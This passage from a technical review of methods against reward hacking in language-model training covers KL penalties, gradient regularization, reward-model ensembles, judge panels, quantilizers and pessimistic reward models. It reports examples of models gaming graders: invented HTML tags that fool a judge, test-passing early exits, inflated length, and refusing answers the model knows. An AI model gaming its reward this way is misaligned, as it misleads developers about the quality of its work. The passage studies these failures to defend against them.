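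The team also trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the answer, and the other came from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was given the correct solution and graded the response from 1 to 5. Both rewards included points for formatting. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, model judge | 1.5B, model judge |
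|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the judge and no regularization, the larger model's accuracy collapsed from 37.5% to 1.9%. Its responses filled with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, and gradient regularization produced higher accuracy still. During the unregularized runs, the gradient grew as the hacking began, so a developer might use its size as a warning sign. But replacing a bad judge can help more than regularization, since an unregularized model reached 72.9% with the program, while the regularized model reached only 67.8% with the judge.

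With the program, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and didn't help the larger one, which fits the reasons RLVR recipes drop it. However, the team used only one β, 0.05, carried over from the RLHF experiments without tuning. A weaker penalty might have done less harm.

Gradient regularization improved accuracy even though the program judged answers correctly. The reward gave up to 3 points for formatting and only 2 for correctness, and the unregularized model concentrated on formatting. The regularized model scored slightly lower on format and higher on math. The unregularized model's focus on formatting counts as reward hacking if the designers mainly wanted correct answers, but they could also have changed the point values.

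On MATH, a harder set of problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without it. After step 250, the unregularized model improved on the easiest fifth of the questions and got worse on the rest. Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as the model hacking the reward by concentrating on easy questions, although ordinary forgetting during a long run could produce the same pattern.

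One result in the paper's appendix complicates the case for replacing KL. When the team tested variants of gradient regularization on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, the best had a win rate of 58.4%. With the same model and task, a tuned KL penalty had reached 62.2% and resets had reached 78.1%. The paper does not say whether the runs were equally long, and each variant had only one run.

### Broad hacks and small models

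Gradient regularization depends on the assumption that hacks are sharp reward peaks and real improvements are not. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the proxy reward has a flat region with wrong scores, their method could cause hacking, and a small gradient would then be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this and say they know of no proxy reward with the problem.

When code is graded by test suites, the hack seems likely to be a flatter optimum than the honest solution, if we measure similarity between programs by their text. A program that exits early with a success code passes whatever else it contains, so many variations of the hack score 1. Changing one character of an honest solution can make it fail every test. The paper includes no coding experiments. The copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries may be another flat optimum, since labelers rewarded copying in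 general rather than a few odd phrases.

The largest policy in these experiments had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models in 2026. No other group appears to have replicated the results yet. A larger model might find broader hacks, or it might represent similar responses in a way that better fits the theory's assumptions.

### Penalizing only suspicious outputs

Another way to reduce the drawbacks of a KL penalty is to apply it only where the proxy looks wrong. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that generate images from text. An image's suspicion score is the share of other images in the batch that it beats under the proxy reward, minus the average share it beats under two auxiliary reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch under the proxy but only 40% and 30% under the other two gets a score of 0.60. At the start of training, the KL penalty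 applies only to the most suspicious 10% of images, and the code adjusts that percentage as suspicion rises or falls.

GARDO also resets the reference model after at most 100 steps, or sooner if the KL passes a threshold. A third component gives extra reward to good images that differ from others for the same prompt. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps. The proxy was GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. PickScore and HPSv3 are models of human preference that GARDO did not use in training.

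| Training | GenEval (proxy) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without diversity credit | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the proxy score of unpenalized training and avoided most of the loss in image quality. But its HPSv3 score fell below the original model's, while the ordinary KL penalty raised that score. The ordinary penalty had also optimized the proxy less by that point, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it protected better against reward hacking or only slowed training.

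A test with a different algorithm, DiffusionNFT, gives a better comparison. After 400 steps, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3. The ordinary penalty needed 1,200 steps to reach 0.90 on GenEval, and its HPSv3 score was then 10.04. GARDO therefore had better image quality at a higher proxy score. The GARDO paper does not test the selective penalty without resets, so it is unclear how much the penalty and the resets each contributed.

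The selective penalty also depends on the auxiliary models, and He and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation. If an image exploits a flaw that all three reward models share, each model scores it above the rest of the batch, so its suspicion score stays near zero and the penalty is not applied.

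## Do ensembles of reward models prevent hacking?

GARDO uses disagreement between reward models to decide where to apply a KL penalty, while a *reward-model ensemble* uses it to change the reward. Developers train several reward models, score every response with each one, and combine the scores into one training reward.

People who use ensembles hope that a hack will work on only some of the reward models. Many networks can fit the same human comparisons about equally well. On responses unlike those in the comparisons, a network's score depends partly on accidents of training, such as its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. If the models were trained separately, a response that one of them badly overrates may get an ordinary score from the rest.

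### Three rules for combining scores

The simplest rule is to train on the mean of the members' scores. *Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest score instead. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

mean(r) − λ × (1/k) Σ_i (r_i − mean(r))²

where r_i is the score from member i, k is the number of members and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The table applies the three rules to an ensemble of three, with λ = 0.5.

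| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Hack that fools one member | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Hack that fools all three | 2.5, 2.6, 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.50 |
| Good answer that one member underrates | 2.0, 2.2, 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

The mean ranks the hack that fools one member slightly above the ordinary answer, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank that hack lower. But all three rules rank the hack that fools every member above the ordinary answer. Raising λ would not help, because the scores for that hack vary just as much as the scores for the ordinary answer. The minimum can also be too cautious, as in the last row, where it ranks a good answer below an ordinary one because a single member underrates the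 good one.

The choice of rule also affects how strong a KL penalty has to be. Suppose the reference policy produces each hack a thousand times less often than the ordinary answer. If developers train on the first member alone, the hack that fools it becomes more common than the ordinary answer once β falls below 0.29. With the mean, the threshold drops to 0.014, and with the two cautious rules the hack never becomes more common. For the hack that fools all three members, the threshold is 0.22 whether developers train on the first member alone or use any of the rules.

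Taking the minimum score across an ensemble requires the members' scores to be comparable, and preference training does not guarantee this. It determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a member could add 10 to all its scores for one prompt and fit the data equally well. The same response would still have the highest mean score, but that member would never supply the minimum for that prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

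### Early results with five members

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the preference labels and the gold scores. The five reward models learned from the same data and differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. In half of the study, the team flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human labelers.

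With best-of-n sampling, optimizing the minimum or using the variance penalty led to no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, with or without noisy labels. Optimizing the mean did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Under PPO, the ensemble's cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 removed the rest without a noticeable loss of performance. In this setup, a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong (β = 0.2) to get the same protection, which considerably reduced its gold score.

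The members' disagreement during training helps explain the result. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean apparently found responses that some members overrated and others did not. Adding a fourth member helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. The cautious rules still helped when each reward model was about as large as the policy.

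The design's random label errors favoured ensembles, because errors without a pattern are unlikely to teach every member the same wrong preference. Real labelers can share a preference, as Ziegler and colleagues' labelers did for copied summaries, and every member could then learn it.

### Different seeds, same hacks

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human preference data and made the ensemble members differ more. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model. This let them compare *pretrain ensembles*, whose members have different pretraining seeds, with *finetune ensembles*, whose members share one pretrained model.

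The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out data like their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time, on both summarization and dialogue. Reward models agreed even less during RLHF, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds.

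That extra diversity helped. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the largest single reward models reached an average win rate of 85.3% against the original policy, as judged by an even larger reward model. Finetune ensembles reached 87.3% and pretrain ensembles 90%. How the rewards were combined mattered less, and the plain mean was usually the best method or close to it.

In RLHF, pretrain ensembles led to a higher reward at a given KL than single models did. Changing β had not done this in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The score from the evaluator, a large reward model, still fell in many runs with single models and finetune ensembles, but with pretrain ensembles it fell only when the members were the smallest size. PaLM 2, used as a separate judge, detected more hacking than the evaluator did. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it probably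 shared some of their errors.

The team then looked for hacks that even pretrain ensembles rewarded, and found five:

- The dialogue model wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its source also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became very short.
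- Those news summaries also left out numbers, which makes a summary harder to contradict.

Training on a single member of the ensemble led to much the same behaviour, so averaging the members could not remove it. For news summaries, ensembles of either kind were little better than a single model, probably because every reward model gave high scores to the same simple strategy.

Reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but they can agree confidently about cases far from their training data. Suppose the preferred answers in the training data are slightly longer, and five reward models learn to add 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 points for every 100 extra words. For 1,000 extra words, they add between 9 and 11 points. Using the lowest of the five scores still rewards extra length without limit. Subtracting a variance penalty with λ = 0.5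 from the mean score stops rewarding extra length, but only after 20,000 extra words.

### How much a shared error costs

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, quantify the problem. Suppose J members have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The mean of their scores is then as reliable as the mean of

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

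members with independent errors.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of a hundred is only about as effective as two independent members. When Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models, an ensemble of four had an effective size of about 1.5. This may be an underestimate, because they measured errors against another learned model, and they prove that any independent noise in such a reference model looks exactly like an error that all the members share.

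Selecting the highest-scoring response makes these errors more damaging. If the combined score's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the best of n responses exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With n = 32 and individual errors of variance 1, this limit is 2.6 for one reward model and 1.2 for five with independent errors. If the five models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.0, so the correlation removes most of the benefit.

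No combination rule can detect a fully shared error. If every member overrates a response by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better and every member had scored it correctly. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an exact answer checker or a careful human review.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result for averaging. It uses the closeness of two rewards on the original model's responses to bound how much the outcomes of training on them can differ, then derives how fast an ensemble's average converges. But averaging more members brings the reward closer to the true reward only to the extent that their errors cancel, so if every member scores long responses too highly, the average will too.

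Afrin and Shihab also compared combination rules on 120 grade-school math problems, using five reward models to choose the best of 32 responses to each problem. The chosen answer was correct 10.0% of the time with the mean, 10.8% with the minimum and 7.5% with the best single model. No rule was reliably better than the mean. Ensembles of five beat single models by 2.8 percentage points on average and overstated the quality of the chosen response less. But the test was weak because the model writing the answers was so small that only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

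### Cheaper ensembles

Each extra member of a full ensemble needs its own training run, memory and pass over every response. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced this computation and memory use by giving one network three scoring layers, or heads. The large network runs once per response, and each head adds only a few thousand parameters. Training then uses the lowest of the three scores.

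Ahmed and colleagues tested this with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. The three-headed model reached about the same gold score as three separate models. It needed one pass over the training data, while each separate model received three. It also saved memory and time during PPO, though the team does not give exact figures. They chose three members because they said more brought no gain, but Coste and colleagues had found that four worked noticeably better than three. Ahmed and colleagues also discuss earlier work on summarization, which found that disagreement between heads on a shared network was only weakly related to actual error.

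Developers can also build an ensemble with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the large network and trains small additions to its weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an addition of rank 16 has about 131,000 parameters, or 0.8% of the original 16.8 million. Each member can have its own additions, so members share the frozen network but differ in more than their final layer. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads in a comparison of the two.

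Weight averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduce the compute needed for scoring instead. Developers still fine-tune several reward models, but they then average the weights into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. According to *UMM-RM*, weight averaging makes reward models more reliable on unfamiliar responses. However, the merged network gives only one score, so developers can no longer take the minimum of several scores or penalize disagreement between models.

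Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the LoRA ensembles and WARM vary only the fine-tuning. The same is true of multiple heads, so all three designs lack the differences in pretraining that helped most in the Google experiments.

### Panels of AI judges

The experiments from 2023 and 2024 used small reward models, often with the same architecture. By 2026, researchers could instead combine language models from different companies as judges. These judges differ in size and training data, so their errors might be less alike.

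In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve math problems without access to the correct answers. Four evaluators judged its solutions: the Qwen model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability that the evaluators gave to the word "Yes" when judging a solution. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

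This average was cautious because one very low probability sharply lowers a mean of logarithms. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the solution scores worse than one that gets 0.2 from all four. The policy would therefore have had trouble raising its reward by fooling only some of the evaluators.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a different kind of shared error, in which judges reject correct answers. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too.

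The team then used a majority vote of five judges as the reward, set to accept about a third of the original model's answers. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about former states. On new questions, the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could name before training. With a single Qwen judge at its strictest setting, the figures were 82% and 98%, so the vote hardly helped. A minimum rule would not fix this kind of error, since it rejects any answer that even one judge rejects.

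All of these runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.2. The penalty preserved other behaviour. Without it, between 22% and 94% of the models' answers to new questions changed. But it did not stop the models from refusing to answer a whole category of questions. When the team blocked the words "I don't know", models trained with single judges named at least 90% of the capitals they had been refusing to name, so they still knew most of them.

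In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for judge ensembles, although they measured answer quality rather than hacking directly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with judges rating each response against a written rubric. Their method, RaRE, combines two judges' ratings and gives more weight to the more certain one. If the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale, the training code replaces the response's reward with the average for its group, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages the response.

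| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by certainty | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

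Simple averaging did better than one judge alone but worse than the other, DeepSeek, alone. The improvement came from dropping disputed responses. GPT-4o mini also graded the final test, but RaRE still came first when a judge from another model family regraded the answers.

The size of the gain is uncertain. In a smaller test, dropping the most disputed 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping only the most disputed 2% lowered it to 0.273. Such a small change in the threshold should not matter so much, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. The confidence intervals for HealthBench cover only variation between prompts, not between training runs. On science questions, where the team did repeat the training five times, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

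Liu and colleagues acknowledge that dropping disputed responses also means a response is not penalized when one judge correctly notices a dangerous error and the other misses it. And the method cannot correct a preference that both judges share. Training with each of the four single judges for which the team reports lengths raised the average response length from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742. For GPT-4o mini, an explicit length penalty reduced the average from 3,869 to 1,815 characters without lowering the score.

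Judges given the same rubric also share its omissions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked its results with three judges from different model families that were not used in training. Stronger training judges were much harder to exploit, though not immune. But when the rubric omitted important faults, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

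## Can training assume the worst about uncertain rewards?

Training on the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models protects only against errors on which its few members disagree. Developers can instead consider a much larger set of possible rewards, such as every reward function that fits the preference data. A *pessimistic objective* scores a response by a low estimate of its reward wherever that reward is uncertain. How low depends on what the developers assume about the true reward, and one of the earliest proposals requires very few assumptions.

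### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of choosing the action with the highest proxy reward. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, illustrates the danger of maximizing a proxy with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash.

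Outputs in the top fraction keep their relative probabilities, so a quantilizer Q never makes an output more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does. If c(y) is the harm that output y causes, and harm is never negative, then

E_Q[c] = Σ_y Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ_y π_ref(y) c(y) = E_ref[c] / q

If 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs are harmful and q is 5%, at most 2% of the quantilizer's outputs are harmful. This limit holds even if the proxy gives the harmful outputs its highest scores, and nobody has to know which outputs are harmful.

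The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/q), or 3.0 nats. Another policy within 3.0 nats of the reference can produce the harmful outputs 53% of the time, because KL limits the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, not the ratio for each output. If the proxy reward is bounded, the optimal policy under a KL penalty also has a cap on every ratio, equal to exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.33 gives a cap of about 20, the same as the quantilizer's. At β = 0.02, a value from the coding experiments, the cap is about 5 × 10²¹.

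A developer can approximate a quantilizer with a language model by sampling 200 responses and returning a random one of the top 10 by proxy reward. No response then becomes more than 20 times as likely as it was under the original model. Best-of-20 has the same cap, but its response ranks on average at the 95th percentile of proxy reward, while the quantilizer's ranks at about the 97th. Taylor proved that no policy with the same cap can get more proxy reward than a quantilizer.

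She also proved that if developers know only a limit on the reference policy's average harm, no policy has a better worst-case guarantee. If a policy makes some output 50 times as likely as the reference policy does, all the harm might come from that output, making the expected harm 50 times as high. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem is the important part of the work, since RLHF already keeps models near a reference policy.

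### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a correction for everything the proxy leaves out. If the correction is never positive and averages no less than −k under the reference policy, then

E_Q[true reward] ≥ E_Q[r] − k/q

The guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an output. Suppose half of the reference policy's outputs are 1,000 points better than their proxy scores and the other half are 1,000 points worse. The average correction to the proxy scores is zero, but a quantilizer might select only from the worse half. Carey proves that when corrections can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only an exact copy of the reference policy has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that that assumption is the right one for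 fully general, autonomous tasks, where actions can have very large good or bad effects.

The cap also has to apply to the whole plan, because an agent that samples from the top 5% at each of five steps can make a harmful sequence 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as likely.

Even when the guarantee holds, it can be too weak to help. In the earlier coding problem, the reference policy hacks 1% of the time and solves the problem honestly 0.2% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1.2% always passes the tests but hacks 83% of the time, which is the most the guarantee allows (1%/1.2%). The limit can also prevent most of the improvement developers want. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 5% solves it at most 0.2% of the time, while the optimal policy with a KL penalty at β = 0.1 solves it 69% of the time.

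Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent leaned until it fell over. The network that imitated the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations did substantially better than one that imitated all of them. In the other two tasks, driving a car and playing pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation but still beat agents trained on the proxy. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey notes that a network trained on a limited set of demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, so it can fall short of the guarantee.

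### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A quantilizer's guarantee allows for hidden harm in any output, including ones that people have compared and preferred. Preference data can narrow this down, because a reward function that gives a very low score to responses that people consistently preferred does not fit the data. Developers can therefore train against the worst reward function among those that do fit. This is a game between the policy and the reward model:

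max over π, min over r: E_π[r] − E_ref[r] + w L(r)

Here L(r) is the reward model's loss on the preference data, and w is the weight on that loss. Training adjusts the policy to raise the formula's value and the reward model to lower it. The formula subtracts the reference policy's average score because comparisons determine only differences between rewards.

Suppose people have compared an ordinary response with a good one, but nobody has compared either with a hack. A standard reward model might score the ordinary response 0, the good one 1 and the hack 5. In the game, training can lower the hack's score to −5 without worsening the model's fit to the comparisons. Lowering the good response's score would worsen that fit, so the policy learns to give the good response.

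Training two large networks against each other is often unstable, because each has to adapt to a changing opponent. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid this with a method called PET, which uses best-of-n sampling in place of a trained policy. PET starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

1. Sample n responses to each prompt in a batch and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
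2. Sample another response from the reference policy.
3. Change the reward model slightly to reduce the first response's score relative to the second's, while keeping its loss on the preference data low.

Choosing the highest-scoring sample is already the best best-of-n policy for the current reward model, so the policy in the game needs no training. After training the reward model, Xu and colleagues freeze it and use PPO without a KL penalty to train a policy against it.

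They tested PET on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and setting n = 64 and w = 10. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL | Win rate without KL penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

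Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, while training on the pessimistic one produced the highest win rate in the table. That policy's KL divergence from the reference was 114 nats, so a large divergence does not by itself indicate reward hacking. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate by almost 5 points, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the penalty excludes good policies.

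However, PET's advantage over ordinary RLHF is small. Its win rate was only 0.6 points higher than PPO's with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and averaging in a second random seed gives 41.4% against 40.5%. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET's summaries to the KL-penalized model's 57.2% of the time but had almost no preference between PET and DPO (50.1%). Xu and colleagues list only one KL weight, 0.05, so a better-tuned penalty might have closed the gap. They also did not test stopping the unpenalized run earlier.

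The second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The same classifier supplied the preference labels and scored the results, so the true reward was known exactly. PET scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for KL-penalized PPO and 95.0 for DPO. The reported average over two seeds implies that PET scored only about 93.9 with the second seed, which is above KL-penalized PPO's score but below DPO's.

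PET also improved best-of-n sampling on summaries, though perhaps not by preventing reward hacking. With the ordinary reward model, the win rate rose from 28.4% at n = 16 to 34.2% at n = 128, so there was no decline for PET to prevent. PET's win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.2%, and its lead shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6. Some of the benefit may come from training the reward model on the kinds of response it later has to rank.

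### What PET's theorem covers

Xu and colleagues prove that their method falls short of any other best-of-n policy by at most an amount proportional to

(C² + 1) / √N

where N is the number of comparisons and C measures how badly the data cover that policy. More precisely, C compares the reward errors that could affect the policy with the errors that would show up in the preference data. If the data say nothing about a kind of response that the policy relies on, C can be infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

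The theorem covers best-of-n sampling, but the policy that reached 114 nats came from PPO. Best-of-64 stays within 3.2 nats of the model that produces the samples, so PPO went far beyond the responses on which the reward model had learned to be pessimistic. Pessimistic training may still have worked because lowering the score of one bad response also lowers the scores of similar ones elsewhere. But the proof does not rule out that a stronger optimizer might find responses the reward model still overrates.

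The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the reward functions the model could learn. This assumption matters for every pessimistic method, because the worst case is taken only over the reward functions considered. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, labelers preferred summaries with copied sentences, so any reward function that fits their comparisons has to reward copying.

Considering more functions creates the opposite problem. If a reward model could assign scores to unfamiliar responses without affecting any others, pessimism would give every unfamiliar response the lowest possible score. An excellent new proof would get the same score as a new way to fool the grader, and the policy would keep to the kinds of response already in the data. Xu and colleagues reply that the preference loss keeps the reward model from becoming too pessimistic, and their high-KL results show that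 the policy can still change a lot. But experiments on summaries and film reviews do not test whether a model can find a correct answer unlike anything in its training data.

### Adding imitation to preference training

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed RPO, a similar game for preference training. According to Xu and colleagues, it differs from PET mainly in keeping the KL penalty. The penalty makes it possible to remove the separate reward model, as in DPO. The result is the DPO loss plus a supervised loss that trains the model to imitate responses in the data.

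The supervised loss follows from two earlier results. The highest value of E_π[r] − β KL is β ln Z, and DPO writes the reward as

r(y) = β ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

Suppose the game measures the policy's reward relative to the preferred responses in the data. Subtracting their average reward from β ln Z cancels the ln Z terms and leaves

−β E_preferred[ln π(y)] + β E_preferred[ln π_ref(y)]

The first term is β times the supervised loss on the preferred responses, and the second does not depend on the policy. Making the reward model pessimistic therefore amounts to making the policy imitate those responses, provided the maximum and minimum in the game can be swapped without changing the result.

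Adding a supervised loss to the DPO loss can correct a weakness in DPO that Rafailov and colleagues identified. In their example, nobody has rated the third of three responses. A policy that gives the responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The supervised loss on the two rated responses is 0.71 for the first policy and 4.61 for the second, so the combined loss is lower for the first policy, which mostly produces rated responses. This would be true even if the third response were the best.

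RPO did not do well in Xu and colleagues' experiments. On summaries, its win rate was 34.0%, compared with 38.8% for DPO and 40.2% for KL-penalized PPO. On film reviews, it scored 93.5, below DPO's 95.0 but above the KL-penalized model's 91.8. They were testing RPO as a rival to their own method, though they used its published code and removed a chat template that had lowered its scores. The models were small. A test of overoptimization would have to compare RPO's loss with DPO's over longer training or at lower values of β.

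### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

AdvPO, which Zhang, Ton and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies pessimism during reinforcement learning without training an ensemble. A reward model usually turns a response into a list of numbers, e(y), and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, v · e(y). AdvPO treats the weights v as uncertain and keeps the rest of the network fixed. Let g be the average list for the policy's responses minus the average for a set of reference responses. If the true weights lie within a distance B of the estimated ones, measured by a matrix M, the smallest possible gain in reward is

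v · g − B √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

The matrix M is large in directions that the preference data cover well. If it is 10,000 in one direction and 4 in another, the penalty for moving one unit is B/100 in the first and B/2 in the second. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only one reward model and one matrix.

The square root has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance in the IBL penalty, but here it measures uncertainty about the reward instead of how unusual a response is. Like IBL, AdvPO cannot penalize a hack that the network represents almost identically to a good answer. Disagreement among heads on a shared network is also only weakly linked to actual error, which is another reason to doubt uncertainty estimates based only on the last layer.

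### Asking for labels where training could go wrong

Pessimistic training avoids responses that developers have little evidence about. Developers can instead collect evidence about them before training, using worst-case reasoning to decide which responses people should label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this *envelope sampling*.

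They consider developers who have a cheap AI judge and can afford a few expert labels. The developers choose some responses for experts to label, use the labels to correct the judge, and then train the policy against it. If the developers choose typical responses from the original model, they will probably miss rare ones that the judge badly overrates.

Envelope sampling considers every reward function within a certain distance of the judge's scores. For each response, it takes the highest probability that training on any of those functions could give it, and it samples responses for labeling in proportion to that number. If training on the current judge would give a response probability s, and the reward could favour it by up to S more points relative to the others, the highest probability is

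s / [s + (1 − s) exp(−S/β)]

In the full method, a second limit on the average size of the judge's error can reduce S for some responses.

Suppose training on the judge would produce three responses with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. With S = 3 and β = 1, envelope sampling would choose them for labeling 54%, 36% and 9% of the time. In practice, the developers first train a temporary model against the uncorrected judge. They then sample responses from it and are more likely to accept those the model rarely gives.

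The theoretical guarantee concerns regret, measured here by the KL-penalized objective J with the true reward. If the corrected judge and the true reward both lie within the assumed distance of the original judge, regret is at most

C V / (2β)

where V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on the labeling distribution. C is the largest ratio between the probability of a response under any policy that training might produce and its probability of being chosen for labeling. If a policy might give some response half the time but the labeling process chooses it once in 1,000 draws, C is at least 500. Envelope sampling makes the worst-case C as small as possible. Like the quantilizer, it relies on a limit on every probability ratio, but it achieves this by changing what people label instead of restricting the policy. The bound is useful only if V is also small, so the developers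 still have to correct the judge well.

### Invented vital signs and agreeable answers

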